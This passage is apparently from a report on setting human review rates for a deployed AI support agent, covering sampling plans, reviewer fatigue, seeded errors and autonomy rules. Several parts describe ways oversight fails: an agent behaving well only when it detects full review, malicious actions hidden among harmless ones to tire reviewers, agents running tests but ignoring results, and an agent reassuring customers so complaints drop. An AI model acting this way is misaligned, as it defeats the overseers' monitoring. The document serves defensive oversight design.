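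Weighting also lets the company review risky cases more often and still estimate the overall error rate. In the earlier example, a tenth of cases are complicated refunds with an error rate of 3.2%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.2%. The company could review half of the complicated refunds and 5% of the other cases.

| Type of case | Cases per week | Errors the agent makes | Review rate | Errors found, on average | Each one stands for | Weighted total |
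|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated refunds | 1,000 | 32 | 50% | 12.8 | 2 | 25.6 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 18 | 5% | 0.72 | 20 | 14.4 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 50 | 9.5% | 13.5 | | 40 |

Dividing 40 by 0.8 again gives 50. If the company ignored the weights and applied the error rate in its 950 reviewed cases to all 10,000, it would estimate 178 errors.

The same 950 reviews spread evenly over all cases would find only 3.8 errors a week. Concentrating them on complicated refunds therefore stops more than three times as many errors. It also makes the weekly estimate slightly more precise, with a standard deviation of 23 errors instead of 26.

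### The cost of a low floor

A low floor saves staff time but makes the estimate much less precise, because each error found represents many others. The table's figures include the correction for missed errors and apply when the company reviews only the random sample. The last column shows how long the company must collect data before the 95% margin of error shrinks to half the estimate, or 25 errors either way.

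| Random review floor | Cases read per week | Errors found per week | Each one stands for | Weeks of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 8 | 6.25 | 2 |
| 5% | 500 | 2 | 25 | 8 |
| 2% | 200 | 0.8 | 62.5 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.4 | 125 | 38 |

If reviewers find two errors in one week at a 5% floor, the agent's usual number of errors could plausibly be from 6 to 181 a week. At a 1% floor, reviewers find no errors in two thirds of weeks, which gives an estimate of zero, while finding one error gives an estimate of 125. The changes a manager sees from week to week would therefore be mostly due to chance.

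Averaging over several weeks helps but mixes old performance with new. The company can partly avoid this tradeoff by using the alarm statistic from the previous section, which is updated after each reviewed case, and saving the weighted estimate for slower decisions about how much to review.

It also takes many clean reviews to show that failures are rare. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system may operate, gives the number of cases needed when none of them contains a failure. With 95% confidence, 299 clean cases show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%. At a 5% floor, the support company takes six weeks to review 2,995 cases. Even then, the conclusion holds only if reviewers notice every failure.

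### Habituation among reviewers of agents' code

The calculations so far have assumed a catch rate of 80%. The company can only know the actual rate by measuring it, and several recent studies suggest that it changes.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a platform for sharing and reviewing code. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The share of reviews that approved the agent's code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half.

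The change was larger between the earliest and latest reviews. When Yu and colleagues grouped the reviews by the reviewer's experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' submissions did not get smaller, so easier work probably doesn't explain the change.

In the same repositories, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. This makes it less likely that reviewers lowered their standards in general, though the comparison covers the whole group rather than each reviewer separately.

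Yu and colleagues think reviewers have probably become used to approving agents' code. The main problem with this conclusion is that the study had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates while it ran. If the code improved, reviewers would be right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments favours habituation, since a reviewer with justified trust would still inspect the code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because even a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better.

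The study's better argument is that approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, approval should have risen for new and experienced reviewers alike. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the data separate the two only roughly. The study justifies checking whether reviewers still catch errors, but it doesn't show that they have stopped.

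### A stricter reviewer can hide an improvement

Reviewers who stay careful can also distort the evidence. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, checking nine areas, including delays, sound quality and conversation structure.

One reviewer worked on every batch. A second joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. When a reviewer this strict scores half the cases, the average falls by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is about three quarters as large as the agent's improvement over the whole period (0.53).

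The two effects almost cancelled out. The raw average rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from no change, so a company that relied on it would have concluded that five months of engineering had achieved nothing. Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month after adjusting for who had scored each recording, and 0.124 when they used only the reviewer who had worked throughout.

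The second reviewer was much stricter than the first about delays (by 1.40 standard deviations) but only slightly stricter about conversation structure (by 0.13). The second reviewer also reported critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings compared with 5.0%. Subtracting a fixed amount from the lenient reviewer's scores would therefore not have solved the problem. The support company should expect a new reviewer to change its figures by different amounts for wrong refunds, broken promises and rude replies.

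Zhang and Esposito could make the adjustment only because the two people had scored cases from the same batches. They recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer from each batch to the next. They give the same advice for AI models that grade an agent's work, since a new version of the model is in effect a new reviewer.

The study covers one agent at one company, and most of the adjustment depends on two people. If both had slowly relaxed their standards, the agent would have seemed to improve. The mix of candidates also changed over the period. However, user outcomes give the adjusted result some support, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This doesn't prove that the agent caused the fall, but it shows how user metrics can help check reviewers' judgments.

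The agent's scores also shifted between recorded software updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new reviews, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The plausible range is one to 21 weeks. Still, a company that suspends its random reviews after a good month will soon lose track of how well its agent is doing.

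### When more review catches less

A third problem is reviewer fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a system that scores a coding agent's proposed actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person for approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of cases. After that, each case lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

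| Cases before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed under full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three versions, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time until the attacker used about 100 harmless ones.

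No people took part in these simulations, and the result follows from the fatigue curve Turan chose. There were only 125 actions, mostly difficult ones, and Turan alone labelled them as safe or dangerous. A company therefore can't use the percentages to decide how much to review. The simulations do show that an estimate of the benefit of more review needs to allow for tired reviewers.

The result also depends on which cases the extra reviews cover. In Turan's simulation, the extra actions are mostly harmless, and they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. In the support company's random reviews, each added case is as likely to contain an error as those already in the sample. Suppose a reviewer there has Turan's fatigue curve with a limit of 25 cases a day. Someone who reads 50 random cases a day catches 87% of the errors in them. Someone who reads 100 catches only 56%,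 but still stops 28% more errors in total.

Fatigue would still distort the company's estimates. When that reviewer goes from 50 cases a day to 100, they find 36% fewer errors per case. The agent would seem to have improved just after the company increased review, and a rule that didn't adjust for fatigue would then reduce review again.

Random reviews can also use up attention that the company needs elsewhere. If the same person checks account deletions and the random sample, reviewing the sample could tire them and make them miss a wrongful deletion. The company could give the two jobs to different people, or have reviewers check deletions before they get tired.

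### Seeded errors

To find out how many errors reviewers catch, the company needs cases where it already knows the answer. It can create them by planting known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among ordinary cases. For instance, a quality team might take a case where the agent correctly offered $60, change the amount to $40, and put it in the review queue. If the reviewer approves it, the software restores the right amount before any money moves.

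Srivastava proposes that organisations should count human review as a safeguard only after someone has measured it this way, at a realistic workload. For systems that could do serious harm, someone outside the team that runs the system should do the measuring. Srivastava admits that such tests are expensive and can be gamed. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework leads to better decisions.

Airports have long used this method. Many have software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of real baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum standard to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

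Planted threats also change how well screeners perform. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and planted images make threats less rare and give screeners feedback. At a 5% review rate, the support company's reviewers see about 2.5 real errors a week in 500 cases, so seeding four errors a week would more than double the number they encounter. This may make them more alert, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the seeding continues.

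The company needs enough seeded errors to estimate the reviewers' catch rate usefully. If reviewers catch 20 out of 25, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 93%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. With 25 seeds, the weighted count of 40 errors would correspond to between 43 and 67 actual errors, and with 100 seeds, to between 46 and 56.

This uncertainty adds to the chance variation in how many real errors the sample contains. If reviewers found F real errors and caught a share k of m seeded ones, the standard deviation of the final estimate, as a fraction of that estimate, is approximately

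√(1/F + (1 − k)/(k × m)).

With a 5% floor, F is about 2 after one week, and the first term is so large that the number of seeds hardly matters. After half a year, F is about 52, and the estimate is 50 ± 9 errors a week with 25 seeds or 50 ± 7 with 100. Planting thousands of seeds would barely narrow that range, so the company would do better to spend the effort on making the seeds realistic.

### Unrealistic and recognisable seeds

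Critics object that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, or that reviewers may recognise them as tests. Either problem would make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose the agent makes 50 errors a week, and reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones. At a 5% floor, they find an average of 1.25 real errors a week, which scales up to 25 across all the agent's work. The company divides 25 by 0.8 and estimates that the agent makes 31 errors a week instead of 50. Planting more errors of the same kind would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

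Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how serious this objection is at airports by having 51 professional screeners rate 600 images with planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a suitcase or bag. The screeners had just received training in spotting these flaws, so they may notice fewer of them in ordinary work.

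A forensic laboratory in Houston came closer to hiding its tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division submitted invented cases through the police property room. The staff copied the packaging and wording of real requests and made up names, addresses and dates. They submitted 973 such cases between 2015 and 2018, and analysts recognized 51 as tests. Analysts may have suspected others without saying so.

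Secrecy matters because people work differently when they know someone is testing them. *Blind testing in firearms* reviews this concern for laboratories, where tests may overstate examiners' accuracy if the examiners recognise them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more mistakes on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

A support company can make better seeds by copying real mistakes into new cases and changing the customer's details. Mistakes taken from past reviews or complaints are ones that a reviewer or customer was able to notice, so the company should also include small underpayments and misread policies. It should report a separate catch rate for each type of mistake. It can also ask reviewers to mark any case they suspect is a test, then compare their results on marked and unmarked seeds.

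Planted errors can reveal poor review even when they are easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers miss half of the obvious planted errors, they probably miss at least half of the subtle real ones. But reviewers who catch nearly all the planted errors may still miss many real ones. The company can therefore treat the catch rate as an upper limit and the corrected number of agent errors as a lower limit.

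### Second readings and rotation

A blind second review, which uses no artificial errors, has another person read a sample of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The Houston laboratory does this for some firearms examinations, although the second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions.

The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of the catch rate. Suppose both read the same 10,000 cases, which contain 50 errors, and each independently catches 80% of them. Each finds 40 errors, and 32 of these are found by both. The first reviewer therefore caught 32 of the second reviewer's 40, or 80%. Multiplying 40 by 40 and dividing by 32 gives the correct total of 50. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

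The method fails when both people miss the same errors. If ten of the 50 errors are too subtle for either reviewer and the other 40 are obvious, both find the same 40. The company would then calculate a catch rate of 100% and a total of 40 errors. Seeded errors can reveal this weakness if the quality team includes subtle ones, so the two methods work better together. A second reading takes as much time as the first, so the company may prefer to do one for only a tenth of reviewed cases.

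Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that nobody reads the same agent's work for too long, and checking long runs of approvals from one person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also favour rotation, along with training reviewers to recognise signs of fatigue. Theirs is a position paper, and neither group tested whether rotation helps. Rotation might plausibly reduce boredom, but the interview study shows that changing reviewers can make results from different periods incomparable.

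If the company replaces reviewers one at a time, assigns cases at random, and gives some cases to both the old and the new reviewer, it can estimate how their standards differ before the old one leaves. If it replaced the whole team on one day, it could not tell a change in the agent from a change in the reviewers.

None of these checks will reveal a mistake that everyone at the company shares. If the reviewers and the quality team all misread a new refund policy, they will approve the same wrong refunds, and nobody will think to plant that error. A customer who knows the policy may complain, so someone outside the review team should carefully read complaints about cases a reviewer has approved, even when there are too few to affect any statistic.

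## Rules for lowering and raising the review rate

Since the 1940s, factories have adjusted how often they inspect products based on recent results. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) defines this practice, continuous sampling, as sampling a stream of products at a frequency that depends on "ongoing inspection results". An oversight rule for an AI agent adjusts how often its cases are reviewed in much the same way, and statisticians have already worked out how the factory plans perform.

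### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge published the first plan of this kind in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items. After finding a defect, go back to step 1 at once.

Suppose the support company sets i at 200 and f at 5%, and assume for now that reviewers catch every error. If the agent's error rate p stays constant, the average share of cases reviewed is

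f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The formula comes from the average length of each step. Full review lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) cases on average, because each error restarts the count. Sampling lasts 1/(fp) cases on average, because reviewers read only a share f of cases and must read 1/p on average to find an error. At an error rate of 0.5%, full review lasts 345 cases and sampling lasts 4,000, of which reviewers read 200. They read 545 of every 4,345 cases, or about 12.5%. At 1.5%, full review lasts about 1,303 cases and sampling only 1,333, so reviewers read 52%. In simulations by Mayureesawan, the formula was a very good approximation for runs of at least 2,000 items, which the agent exceeds every week by handling 10,000 cases.

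The review rate quadruples automatically when the agent gets worse. A fixed rate of 12.5% would require the same amount of review in normal times but would let 131 errors a week through after the deterioration, compared with 72 under Dodge's plan. Under that plan, the number of errors that get through peaks at about 76 a week, when the agent's error rate is 1.25%. At higher error rates, the agent spends so much time under full review that fewer of its errors reach users.

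The plan reacts quickly because it uses inspection results, which are available as soon as someone has read the case. During sampling, each error has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so an average of 19 errors get through before reviewers find one, however high the new error rate is. If the company waited for complaints, 864 errors would reach users before the first complaint arrived. Dodge's plan is a good precedent for basing review on what reviewers find, but it doesn't support basing review on outcomes that arrive six weeks later.

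The figures also depend on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch only 80%, they have less evidence for returning to full review. At an error rate of 1.5%, they would then read 37% of cases instead of 52%, and 106 errors a week would reach users instead of 72.

The assumption of a constant error rate matters even more. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still limits the share of defects that get through if the rate varies, but with the company's settings the limit rises from 0.76% of cases to 8.6%. Hryniewicz reports that this worst case was later described as the work of an "evil demon" who knows the inspection schedule and makes only good items during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. Critics find this unrealistic for a factory. It is more plausible for an agent that can tell when people are reading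 everything, so the company should hide the current review rate from the agent.

### Fewer switches and more levels

A practical weakness of Dodge's plan is that a single defect triggers full inspection. At its ordinary error rate, the support agent would return to full review more than twice a week, for about six hours each time. Reviewers would have to go from reading three cases an hour to 60.

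In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed CSP-2, a version in which inspectors return to full inspection only if they find a second defect soon after the first. The table is based on the assumptions that "soon" means within the next 200 sampled cases and that reviewers catch every error.

| Plan | Agent's error rate | Share of cases reviewed | Errors reaching users per week | Returns to full review per week |
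|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge's original | 0.5% | 12.5% | 44 | 2.3 |
| Dodge's original | 1.5% | 52% | 72 | 3.8 |
| CSP-2 | 0.5% | 8% | 46 | 0.9 |
| CSP-2 | 1.5% | 36% | 97 | 2.5 |

CSP-2 makes staffing easier but gives less protection when quality suddenly drops. Another version therefore has inspectors check the next four items whenever they find a defect during sampling, and return to full inspection if any of the four is defective.

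Hryniewicz also reviews plans with several sampling levels, which are closer to what people now propose for agents. In one, a long enough run of good items moves inspection to the next lower rate, and a defect moves it back one level. A "tightened" version returns to full inspection after any defect, which suits a process that can deteriorate suddenly. Bourke (2002) used CUSUM charts, the running sums described earlier, to decide when to start sampling and when to return to full inspection. For the same limit on outgoing defects, the worst-case interval between these returns was much longer than under the older plans.

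Belyaev's (1975) plan makes full inspection harder to leave. Each defect adds i to the number of good items still required, so an agent with an error rate of 1/i or more will, in the long run, remain under full review. If i is 200, that would include the support agent at its ordinary error rate. If i is 100, the boundary is 1%, so the plan would eventually release an agent with a 0.5% error rate but keep one with a 1.5% rate under full review. The plan has an advantage over Dodge's rule, under which even a poor agent occasionally gets through 200 cases without an error and returns to sampling.

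### Switching rules for batches

Many factories inspect goods in batches, accepting or rejecting each one according to the defects in a sample. ISO (1999), the International Organization for Standardization, covers this in its standard ISO 2859-1, whose scope extends to records and administrative procedures. The standard has three intensities of inspection, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the rules for moving between them:

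| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five consecutive batches pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Stop sampling inspection |
| Normal | The switching score reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal |

The switching score makes reducing inspection slow. According to Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for testing software, each accepted batch adds two points in the simplest sampling plans, and a rejected batch resets the score to zero. Inspectors need 15 accepted batches in a row before they can reduce inspection, but a single rejection ends the reduction. Production must also be steady, and the responsible authority must approve. ISO describes tighter inspection as protection for the consumer and reduced inspection as an incentive that the authority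 may grant, so a good record makes a producer eligible for reduced inspection but doesn't guarantee it.

The support company could use this approach by treating each week's cases as a batch. Suppose reviewers read 500 cases a week, again catch every error, and accept the week if they find at most five. An agent with an error rate of 1.5% passes only 24% of weeks, so its chance of passing any particular 15 in a row is less than one in a billion. The drawback is that a good agent also stays under normal review for a long time. With an error rate of 0.5%, it passes about 96% of weeks but needs about 21 weeks on average to pass 15 in a row.

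ISO (2026) has issued a new edition of the standard that also covers skip-lot inspection, where inspectors skip some batches entirely. A company that wants to follow the standard should take the exact numbers from that edition. Skipping whole weeks of an agent's work would be a poor way to save time, since the error rate can change during those weeks.

### When a review pays for itself

These plans control errors, but they don't determine how many errors are worth preventing. For that, the company needs to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is expected to prevent. A review pays for itself if

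error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of a review.

Suppose a harmful error causes a loss of $400, a review costs $2, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. A review breaks even at an error rate of 2 / (0.8 × 400), or 0.625%. At the ordinary error rate of 0.5%, a review prevents an average loss of $1.60, which is less than it costs. At 1.5%, it prevents $4.80. If reviewers caught 80% of errors under any workload, the company should review nothing at the 0.5% rate and everything at the 1.5% rate.

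The loss has to include harm to the customer, even if the company never pays for it. If the company counted only errors that lead to a complaint, the average loss would fall to $120 and the break-even rate would rise to 2.1%. The company would then stop reviewing even after the agent's error rate had tripled, and customers who didn't notice their losses would bear most of the cost.

Some cases can also deserve review when the average error rate is low. In the earlier example, the error rate was 3.2% for complicated refunds and 0.2% for other cases. A review prevents about $10 of loss on a complicated refund and 64 cents on any other case. The company should review every complicated refund even though the agent's overall error rate is below the break-even point.

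The random review floor is worth paying for because it gives the company the error rate that the cost rule needs, even though the rule itself seems to give no reason to review the remaining cases. At a 5% floor and the ordinary error rate, 500 reviews a week cost $1,000 and prevent $800 of loss, for a net cost of $200 a week.

In return, the company finds out sooner when the agent gets worse. Random review detects a tripling of the error rate about six weeks before complaints do, according to the cautious formula used earlier. Each week of full review after detection costs $20,000 and prevents $48,000 of loss, a net gain of $28,000. Six extra weeks are therefore worth about $168,000, as much as the floor costs in 16 years. The floor pays for itself if the agent gets this much worse more than once every 16 years, which seems very likely for software that the company updates several times a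 year.

### How much evidence a reduction needs

To justify less review, the company has to show that the error rate is low. Suppose reviewers read n random cases and find no serious harm, such as a wrongly deleted account. If the true rate of such harm were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n.

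To rule out a serious harm rate of one case in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 cases without finding any serious harm. At a 5% review rate, that takes 60 weeks. An agent that caused serious harm at exactly that rate would do so about once a week, so about 60 incidents would occur in that time. If reviewers miss a fifth of serious errors, the time rises to 75 weeks. If they miss none but find one case, it rises to about 95 weeks.

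Few companies keep the same model, instructions and refund policy for more than a year, so the evidence would often be out of date before it was complete. This is a good reason to leave rare, serious harms out of the rule for lowering review and to rely on full review or reversible actions for them instead.

Ordinary errors are common enough for a company to gather the evidence in time, though slowly. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below the break-even point of 0.625%, and the true rate is 0.5%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the company would need about 14,000 random reviews for a 50% chance of reaching that confidence, which would take 28 weeks at a 5% review rate. If the true rate were 0.2%, about 2,000 reviews would usually be enough. A company can therefore reduce review fairly quickly where the agent's error rate is far below the break-even point,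 but it has to wait longer where the rate is only slightly below it.

Both calculations assume that the agent stays the same throughout and that the company chose the sample size in advance. If the company instead checks every week and cuts review the first time the bound looks low enough, it will be wrong more than 5% of the time because of the problem with repeated tests described earlier.

### Promotion and demotion rules for agents

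Recent proposals for agents usually replace a continuous review rate with a few levels of autonomy. They give more detail on who may change the level than on how much evidence a change requires.

*The Digital Apprentice* has the most explicit promotion rule. It divides an agent's work on one skill into equal windows of consecutive outputs and records the share that people had to correct. To move up a level, the agent must meet these conditions:

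- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is below a fixed limit.
- If a validated automatic scorer is available, enough of the outputs reach an acceptable score.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

Demotion needs no authorisation and happens automatically when the correction rate exceeds a second limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar. The agent then has to qualify again from the start.

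The requirement to improve is a poor test for an agent that is already good. If people corrected nothing three windows ago, the current rate can't be lower, so a flawless agent would never qualify. An agent can also meet the requirement by chance. If people correct an average of two outputs per window and the agent doesn't change, the current count will be lower than the earlier one about 40% of the time. Staying below a fixed limit over enough cases would be better evidence.

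The demotion rule can miss a decline in the agent's work at the highest level, where people step in only when something exceptional happens, so the correction rate can stay low. Random reviews would fix this. The paper does recommend seeded checks to see whether reviewers are still attentive.

In the paper's pilot study, a language model scored answers to 40 to 60 prompts under each set of conditions. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot included no promotions or demotions, so it doesn't show whether either rule works.

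Larsen and Moghaddam set four trust levels, from drafting to acting freely, but always require approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold, however well the agent has done elsewhere. The agent cannot write to the file that records its trust level, and ordinary software checks the level each time the agent acts. If a trial goes badly, a person can reset the skill to drafting only, and the department can return to its old tools the same day.

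These safeguards are sensible, but I would not use the proposed main measure for a trial, the time the agent takes to reach full autonomy. Larsen and Moghaddam would check it against how often performance regresses and how often staff undo a promotion. Even so, a manager judged on how soon the agent reaches full autonomy has a reason to approve promotions on weak evidence. Nobody has tested the trust levels in a deployment.

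*Soei* proposes autonomy gates for coding agents, not yet tested, based on whether independent checks support what the agents report. In 45 real sessions from one developer, only 42% of the tasks that agents marked complete after editing code had such a check between the edit and the claim. The paper proposes requiring at least 95% before several agents can build on one another's work. However, the prototype recorded only that a check had run, so a failed test counted as proof, and an agent could meet the target by running tests and ignoring the results.

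*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) presents the framework with the most relevant tests. It distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that applies to the present situation. For example, last month's reviews of refund cases may be accurate but be little help in judging the agent once the company has rewritten its refund policy. In this framework, an agent's permissions depend on the evidence that currently applies, and they can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation it acts for.

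Shajari ran controlled scenarios with a trading agent and a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the system cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and stopped live trading. It restored the old permissions when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also led to tighter limits, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Given the same evidence but a more risk-tolerant policy, the system let the agent continue live trading with a $5,000 limit, so the agent's permissions depended on the policy as well as the evidence.

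In another scenario, the agent's permissions shrank after the system had authorised an order, and the system rejected the order before it reached the broker. A support company faces the same problem if it raises the review rate while refunds are waiting in a queue. The new rate should apply to those refunds too.

The scenarios show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules lead to good decisions. Shajari also describes gradually expanding an agent's permissions after a sustained good record, but did not test this. The published tests of these proposals therefore cover only restricting an agent and restoring permissions it had before. None shows that an agent with a good record can safely be given more freedom than it has ever had.

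### Should good outcomes lower review?

Under a symmetric rule, the review rate rises when complaints rise and falls when they fall. Under a one-way rule, bad outcomes can raise the rate, but good outcomes alone can't lower it. Lowering it requires other evidence, normally the errors that reviewers find in a random sample.

The argument for a one-way rule is that complaints can fall for many reasons unrelated to errors. Suppose the company starts answering more quickly, and the complaint rate among customers unaffected by errors falls from 1% to 0.7%. At a 5% review rate, weekly complaints fall from 114 to 84, although the agent makes as many harmful errors as before. A symmetric rule would lower the review rate in response. If the agent's error rate then tripled, complaints would rise only to 112, still below the original 114.

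Complaints can also rise for unrelated reasons, but raising the review rate unnecessarily is the cheaper mistake. Suppose the company goes from 5% review to full review for a week. If the agent has not changed, the 9,500 extra reviews cost $3,800 more than they save. If its error rate has tripled, they save $26,600 more than they cost. Full review is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-eight chance that the agent has deteriorated. A rise in complaints can justify full review long before there is proof that the agent has deteriorated.

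However, the cost comparison alone does not justify a one-way rule, because the same one-in-eight threshold applies when a company decides whether to end full review. Good outcomes should therefore count if they make deterioration less likely. They deserve less weight than bad ones because they are easier to produce without better work, and because managers who want to save money will look for them.

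The main objection to a one-way rule is that false alarms raise the review rate and it never comes back down. Suppose three outcome signals each give one false alarm a year, and each alarm adds ten percentage points to the review rate. After three years, a company that started at 5% would be reviewing 95% of cases even though its agent had gotten no worse, and its weekly review cost would have risen from $1,000 to $19,000.

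This flaw is less serious because extra review quickly produces the evidence needed to lower the rate again. At a 50% review rate, reviewers who catch 80% of errors find about 20 a week if the agent is unchanged and about 60 if its error rate has tripled, so one week is usually enough to tell the difference. The company can therefore end an increase triggered by complaints if the random reviews find nothing unusual. A false alarm then costs about $9,000 in reviewers' time, but the extra reviews prevent $7,200 of losses.

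Before it cuts review, the company can require both good results from the random sample and no rise in complaints. If complaints had risen, the company would then keep its review rate even when the reviewers' findings seem to support a cut, as they might if the reviewers and the agent had misunderstood the same policy. This rule also answers a critic who could object that the company is throwing away useful data, since a week of complaints is about as informative as 500 reviews.

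The ratchet is harder to avoid when harm is rare and serious. After one wrongly deleted account, a week of clean reviews is almost no evidence that it won't happen again, so the company may have to keep full review for years or redesign the action so that staff can reverse it. I think this is acceptable, because the alternative is to reduce protection based on data that could not reveal the danger.

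### A sample rule

A written rule has to start from any legal minimum. *Soei* summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring effective human oversight, including the ability to understand an AI system's outputs and decide not to use them. It summarises Article 12 as requiring automatic logs over the lifetime of high-risk systems. Neither summary gives a minimum percentage of cases to review. But a person who sees 5% of decisions can't reject the other 95% before they take effect, so a company whose agent falls under these duties would need some other way to stop or reverse the agent's actions. The company should have a lawyer confirm whether its system counts as high-risk and which duties currently apply, and raise the rates below if necessary.

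The support company could divide its cases by the worst plausible result of an error. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has tested this combination.

| Tier | Examples | Review rate at launch | Lowest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or permanent harm | Deleting an account, very large payments | 100% | 100% |
| Costly but reversible | Complicated refunds | 100% | 20% |
| Routine | Small refunds, delivery questions | 20% | 5% |

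If a tenth of the cases fall into each of the top two tiers, reviewers read 3,600 cases a week at launch and 1,600 once every tier has reached its lowest rate. The rule could then read as follows:

1. Software chooses the cases for review at random within each tier and records the probability of selection. Staff may review additional cases, but those don't count towards the estimated error rate.
2. If complaints or reversals trigger an alarm, after correction for the lag and the past review rate, the company raises the affected tier to at least 50% within one working day. It keeps that rate for at least a week. If random reviews then find no more errors than usual, the tier goes back to its previous rate.
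3. If random reviews themselves trigger an alarm, the tier goes to full review. It stays there until the company has found the cause and the tier meets the conditions for a reduction.
4. After one confirmed case of serious harm, staff review every action of that type, whichever tier it was in.
5. The company may halve a tier's rate, down to the permitted minimum, only if all of these conditions hold:
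   - Random reviews show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate, corrected for missed errors, is below the break-even point for that tier.
   - Reviewers have recently caught at least 75% of 100 realistic seeded errors.
   - At least 12 weeks have passed since launch or the last change in the tier's rate, apart from temporary increases under point 2.
   - No alarm based on outcomes remains unexplained.
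6. A named manager who doesn't answer for the cost of review signs each reduction and records the reasons. Any reviewer may ask for an increase, and the agent can't change the rates or the data behind them.
7. After a change of model, instructions, tools or refund policy, the affected tiers return to their launch rates. Actions still in the queue go through the new rates.
8. If a tier has been under full review for eight weeks because of errors and has not improved, the company takes that work away from the agent.

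The 12-week wait allows six weeks for complaints to arrive and another six for enough of them to accumulate. It also prevents the swings in the review rate that late outcomes can cause. For routine cases with an error rate of 0.2%, two or three weeks of reviews would usually satisfy the statistical condition, so the company could usually lower the rate as soon as the wait ended. It could cut routine review to 10% after 12 weeks and to 5% after 24. Complicated refunds with an error rate of 3.2% would stay under full review until the agent improved.

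The reset after each change will probably be the least popular part. If the company replaces its model every four months, routine review will never fall to 5%, and reviewing at 20% instead costs an extra $2,400 a week. The company can reduce this cost by testing the new model on stored cases with known answers before launch. Shajari would let an agent keep the permissions for which the old evidence still applies, so a change to the refund tool need not affect delivery questions. But the company should have to show that the evidence still applies, because a new model can make different mistakes from the old one even if their test scores are the same.

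## When the agent influences the metric that sets its oversight

Suppose an update triples the support agent's error rate to 1.5% and also makes it more reassuring, so that it tells every customer it has checked the amount carefully and they don't need to do anything else. At a 5% review rate, 144 harmful errors reach users each week instead of 48. But only 8% of harmed customers complain, down from 30%, so total weekly complaints fall from about 114 to 110.

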